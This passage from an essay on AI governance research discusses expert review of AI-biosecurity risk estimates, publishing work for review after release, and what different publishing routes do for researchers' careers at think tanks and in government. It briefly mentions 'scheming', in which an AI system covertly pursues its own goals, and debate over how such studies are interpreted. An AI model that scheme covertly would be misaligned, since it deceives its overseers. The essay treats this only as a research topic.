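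The six experts and five superforecasters reviewed these estimates in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts who were available, but deliberately included some whose published work showed different views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters, and Righetti didn't know their opinions. The suggested time was about five hours. Experts got $1,000 each and superforecasters $400 each, for a total of $8,000.

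The reviewers read a draft that explained Righetti's reasoning, then gave a low and a high figure for each part of the model. An online tool showed them what their figures implied, and they could depart from it in a final overall estimate. Afterwards they saw a summary of the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Righetti also alerted people whose answers contained clear errors. These are the median estimates, before any safeguards:

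| Estimate | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic today | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| The same with more capable AI | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year today | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| The same with more capable AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The gaps between these medians are small compared with the uncertainty. The reviewers' range for the 8,000 deaths was 550 to 250,000, and on some questions individual reviewers' ranges didn't overlap.

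But a company deciding whether to add safeguards cares most about the increase, and the reviewers seem to agree less with Righetti on that. Righetti's figures imply 12,000 extra deaths a year, while the difference between the reviewers' medians is 6,000 for the whole group and only 2,000 for the experts. This comparison is crude, because the difference between two medians isn't the median difference, but it suggests that the review supported the rough scale of the risk more than it supported Righetti's estimate of the increase.

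The review was good at exposing assumptions. For example, both groups thought the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic depended on the attacker's training, while Righetti had used one figure for all attackers. An ordinary referee might have made the same comment but wouldn't have put a number on it.

The review couldn't test whether the forecasts were right, because there is no record of such epidemics to compare them with. The reviewers had also seen Righetti's numbers first, which probably pulled their answers towards his. The report acknowledges this and cites a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters who hadn't seen them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises that survey. Righetti found its answers broadly similar for a more dangerous scenario, in which AI also helps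 to discover new viruses. The two exercises weren't fully independent, since the five superforecasters had taken part in both.

Few governance papers could use this method directly, because it suits reports whose conclusions depend on a handful of uncertain numbers. The incident-reporting paper has no such numbers, but its author could ask reviewers to estimate how many incidents companies would report each year and what it would cost to handle them.

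### Reviewing work that is already public

Experts can also review work after it is published. The Unjournal has evaluated a few papers related to AI governance, including a survey of experts on best practices for developers of very advanced AI. Its experience with a forum post shows how hard it is to review work in time.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued on the EA Forum that reinforcement learning, used to improve a language model after its initial training, was far less efficient than that training and might be near its practical limit. He had to estimate slopes by eye from companies' charts, some of which had no numbers on their axes. Checking that kind of inference is slow and dull, but an organisation can pay someone to do it.

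Six months later, The Unjournal was still asking its advisers and potential evaluators whether to review the post (*AI Safety & Governance Evaluation*, 2026). By then newer training methods had apparently got past some of the plateaus, and David Manheim had published a critique of a related argument. The post had attracted a lot of attention, including a themed week on the forum, but The Unjournal knew of no independent check of Ord's chain of calculations.

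### Reviewers from the same circle

Any of these checks can fail if the reviewers share the author's assumptions. An article in Transformer describes AI safety as a small community whose members often have the same funders, employers and friends, and sometimes live together. They can mistake agreement for evidence. The article cites researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, to research on ape language from fifty years ago. They worried that scientists who already expect dangerous behaviour would read too much into ambiguous results. The researchers take the risk seriously and want more careful claims about it.

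Traditional peer review doesn't catch every mistake. Overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly use ChatGPT to write their reports, enough that the organisers of the ICML conference publicly condemned the practice. Review inside companies can be worse. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

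Lack of time, the usual objection, is a reason not to wait a year for a journal, but it doesn't justify asking only friends for comments. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel they can't be "standing around writing". Governance researchers face more ordinary deadlines, since even a flawless paper is no use to a committee that voted last month. Righetti's 11 reviewers, though, needed no more than two months, and a safety regulator from another industry could probably read a 20-page draft in an afternoon.

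## What does each route do for a researcher's career?

Publications also build career capital, meaning the skills, reputation, contacts and credentials that help someone get later jobs. How much a publication helps depends mostly on the employer. Universities count journal articles and mostly ignore forum posts. Think tanks want people who can write a good policy paper, which they tend to assess with a test or a writing sample. In government, the value of a publication varies with the job.

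### Universities

One academic wrote on the EA Forum that writing posts takes time away from the grant applications, journal papers and books that count for tenure, promotion and annual reviews. According to this academic, a 9,000-word forum post can't go on an academic CV and "counts for absolutely nothing" in an academic career, though the same text would count for a lot as a peer-reviewed article.

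This is one person's account, but it makes sense. Most people on a hiring committee work on other subjects and can't easily judge a paper on AI regulation, so they rely on the journal's decision to accept it. The discipline has to recognise the journal, but peer review isn't always necessary. American law schools, for example, give credit for articles in student-edited journals.

A post can still help academics indirectly if the comments improve a later article. The same academic suggested labelling posts as rough drafts for a particular journal and asking readers for comments that would help get them published there. Even *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum* says many people should write for journals or arXiv instead, or as well.

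The academic's bigger idea was to start new journals, with titles such as "Existential Risk Review", that would publish polished, peer-reviewed versions of forum posts. Editors would look for posts that had attracted votes and comments, then invite the authors to revise them. Selection and review could be simpler than at most journals. The academic thought most colleagues would accept any journal that looked like one and actually reviewed its papers.

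New journals could bring back much of what forum users dislike, including slow, private reviews and paywalls. They would have to keep the forum's open discussion while adding review, and they would need good editors. One academic knew many junior colleagues who would happily do 30 hours of editing a month for an extra $30,000 a year, or about $83 an hour.

For a new journal, reputation looks like a harder problem than money. Many departments care which journal a paper is in, and a journal whose editors, authors and referees all came from effective altruism would start with little standing outside that movement. An assistant professor with a good paper would probably still do better to send it to an established journal.

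### Think tanks

Ten notices for research jobs and fellowships, nearly all from 2026, give some idea of what think tanks want. Three are from GovAI, three from RAND, two from IAPS and two from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. None of the ten requires a peer-reviewed article. Four require a degree, and a fifth requires either a graduate degree or five years' experience. Four applications include a writing sample, four others include a work test or written task, and one more may include a test. None of the positions requires government experience, though policy or government experience is an advantage for most.

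| Employer (notices) | Degree | Publications | Test or sample | Policy experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI (3) | Not required | Not required | Paid work test | Helpful |
| IAPS (2) | None listed | None listed | Written task for fellows, possible paid test for researchers | A strong plus for fellows |
| RAND (3) | Required, usually with experience | Useful but not required | Writing sample in two of the three | Government experience preferred |
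| CSET (2) | Bachelor's for analysts, graduate degree or five years' experience for fellows | None listed | Writing sample | Two years' research and policy analysis for analysts, national security experience valued for fellows |

These jobs aren't easy to get, even though they have no formal requirements. According to GovAI's *Research Fellow* notice, the most promising candidates typically have several years of relevant experience and a record of high-quality work. Candidates who reach the work test must also write a detailed research agenda for their first two years. Fellows can produce academic publications, policy memos, reports or blog posts. People with less experience can use the same form to apply for the one-year post described in GovAI's *Research Scholar* notice, which has no educational requirements.

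IAPS puts more weight on speed. Its job advert *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* lists the ability to write quickly, clearly and with transparent reasoning among the most important qualities. For its *Senior Researcher* post, IAPS expected the most competitive applicants to have at least five years' experience, but this wasn't a hard requirement because IAPS would test the relevant skills.

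RAND's requirements are more formal. Its lowest grade for these jobs requires a PhD, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. Applicants for RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) must also have produced rigorous research, which can be policy reports, academic publications, technical memoranda or comparable professional work. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* lists published research or commentary only as a preference. An older notice, RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident*, accepted personal blog posts as a sign of interest in the subject. A forum post might therefore support an application to RAND, but it can't replace the required degree.

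CSET accepts many kinds of writing sample from job applicants. For the jobs in CSET's *Research Analysts*, a two-page extract from a class paper is enough. For the more senior post in *Research Fellow Applications*, the ideal sample is policy-oriented and has a single author. *Data Research Analyst* repeats that preference and adds a code sample. *Content & Digital Communications Lead* explicitly accepts a blog post, though that is a communications job.

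The preference for a single author is a small reason to write something alone, because governance papers often have many authors. One of the papers that GovAI highlighted from 2025, on infrastructure for AI agents, has eight. Being one of the eight looks good on a CV but doesn't show a stranger which parts that person wrote. The incident-reporting paper would suit CSET well if its author wrote it alone, whether or not it had been published.

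Job notices are limited evidence because they list minimum requirements, not what successful candidates had. If two candidates both do well on the work test, the employer might choose the one with an article in a good journal.

### Government and AI companies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, looks for different records for different jobs. Its *Research Scientist* post requires evidence of excellent research, which can be peer-reviewed publications, technical reports or equivalent work. For its *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* post, AISI wanted someone who could explain complex research to policymakers and get things done in Whitehall. The ideal candidate for its *Technical Engagement Lead* post had a record of writing or making technical material on AI for non-specialists, so a good blog would help more than a journal article with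 that application.

The Horizon Fellowship helps people with technical and other professional backgrounds move into US government. Its selectors value attitude, ability and knowledge above formal credentials, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). Applicants don't need policy experience and can show expertise through coursework, jobs, research projects, policy writing or serious self-study.

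It is harder to say what AI companies look for in governance researchers. Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows went on to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but that doesn't show how much the companies cared about what the fellows had published.

For many jobs, publications may hardly matter. GovAI says the people most in demand include operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals. Researchers who follow the advocates' advice to leave research would compete for some of these jobs, and experience of organising things or dealing with officials would probably help them more than another paper.

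### Fellowships as a way in

A fellowship lets people enter the field without a publication record, because they produce work during it. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays fellows £12,000 for three months in London. They spend two weeks exploring the field, then choose a project with a supervisor's help. The result can be a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post. Having the supervisor as a reference may be as valuable as what the fellow writes, since GovAI and IAPS both check references before hiring researchers.

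IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers a research track, which should lead to publishable work, and an applied track for people who would rather run workshops or help with policy memos. Former fellows have written in several formats. Dave Banerjee wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering and hidden loyalties, and now works at IAPS. Sumaya Nur Adan wrote a commentary on the international network of AI safety institutes and later co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access. Severin Field published a blog post on AI researchers' views of self-improving AI and contributed to a report on democratic oversight.

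Fellowships at GovAI and IAPS accept few applicants. GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. It hosted either 81 or 74 seasonal fellows, as its annual report gives both figures. If all the applications were for these fellowships, roughly one in 220 to 240 succeeded. IAPS (2025) chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, or fewer than one in 190. Both programmes are growing, but they turn away so many people that a rejection is weak evidence about an applicant's ability.

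GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were studying, in temporary roles or working in other fields, including other parts of AI safety. GovAI gives no comparison with similar people who didn't get a place, so these figures don't show how much the fellowship helped.

Many fellows were already well qualified. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include Calvin Duff, who had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and completed a GovAI fellowship. Another IAPS fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, had been a senior official in the US Department of the Army. People like them could probably have found jobs in AI policy without a fellowship. Following up the applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better idea of what the fellowships add.

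The figures are even weaker evidence about where to publish, because they don't separate fellows who wrote journal articles from those who wrote reports or blog posts. Even if the fellowships caused all of the later success, the choice of venue might not have affected it.

### Newcomers and independent researchers

In the LessWrong argument about conference papers, one supporter of peer review said that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without a record that outsiders can check. An official who has never heard of LessWrong can look up a journal in a minute, but won't know whether 150 karma is a lot. The supporter also worried that people who never write a peer-reviewed paper don't learn how to, and so can't move to academic venues later.

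The neuroscience-minded opponent had worked full-time on AI alignment for two years without publishing any peer-reviewed papers on it, and thought that blog posts and emails had reached far more neuroscientists than journal papers would have in that time. The supporter replied that the opponent was unusually proactive and, unlike many newcomers, had a PhD.

The opponent also objected that employers and funders already reward visible signs of progress more than progress itself. Academics make the same complaint about colleagues who exaggerate their results or split them across too many papers. That may be a good reason for funders not to push everyone towards journals, but a newcomer who needs a job next year still needs some work to show employers.

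Forum writing can also help newcomers get noticed before they have any credentials, which matters because some jobs aren't advertised. IAPS asked people to send its frontier security notice directly to strong candidates and not to post it publicly. GovAI says recommendations from its network have always been one of its best ways to find strong candidates. Someone whose posts the staff have read and liked is more likely to hear about these jobs, though they would still have to pass the selection process.

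Forums have barriers too. People who want to write for the EA Forum but never do often lack time or confidence, or feel like impostors. So the newcomers who get noticed there may be more confident than the others, but not necessarily better researchers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, is probably the best-known example of someone who built a reputation through forum posts. In 2021 he posted a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026 on LessWrong, and he joined OpenAI the following year. But he was already working in AI safety research when he wrote it, and the timing doesn't prove that the post got him the job. The opponent with the PhD wasn't starting from nothing either. We hear about such people because they did well, and there is no record of how many others posted for years and got no replies.

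In an EA Forum post, one independent researcher described a more discouraging experience. The researcher took part in two AI governance programmes in one summer and produced a 24-page research paper and an advocacy piece. The advocacy piece won an award, but neither programme published participants' work. The researcher then asked three arXiv authors for the endorsement that newcomers need, and none replied.

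The researcher eventually wrote a shorter, funnier version for Substack and the EA Forum, cutting a section on the history of censorship to one paragraph. The full paper went on LinkedIn, where it soon dropped out of people's feeds. The researcher called publishing a Catch-22, because people need a reputation to publish and need to publish to get a reputation.

SSRN might have hosted the full paper, and a journal with double-blind review would have hidden the author's lack of an institution from its referees. But people don't find a paper just because it's on a server. The researcher's model was the Rutgers Optimality Archive, a free collection of papers on one theory in linguistics. It accepted the researcher's master's thesis without requiring an affiliation, and others still cite the thesis because linguists who work on that theory know to look there. AI governance could use something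 similar, though someone would have to maintain it and persuade people to check it.

Leaving the paper unpublished may have hurt the researcher's job applications less than it seemed to. CSET accepts class papers as writing samples, and RAND has accepted coursework and master's theses, so the researcher could have sent either of them the full 24-page paper unchanged. The bigger loss was that nobody could come across the paper and get in touch.
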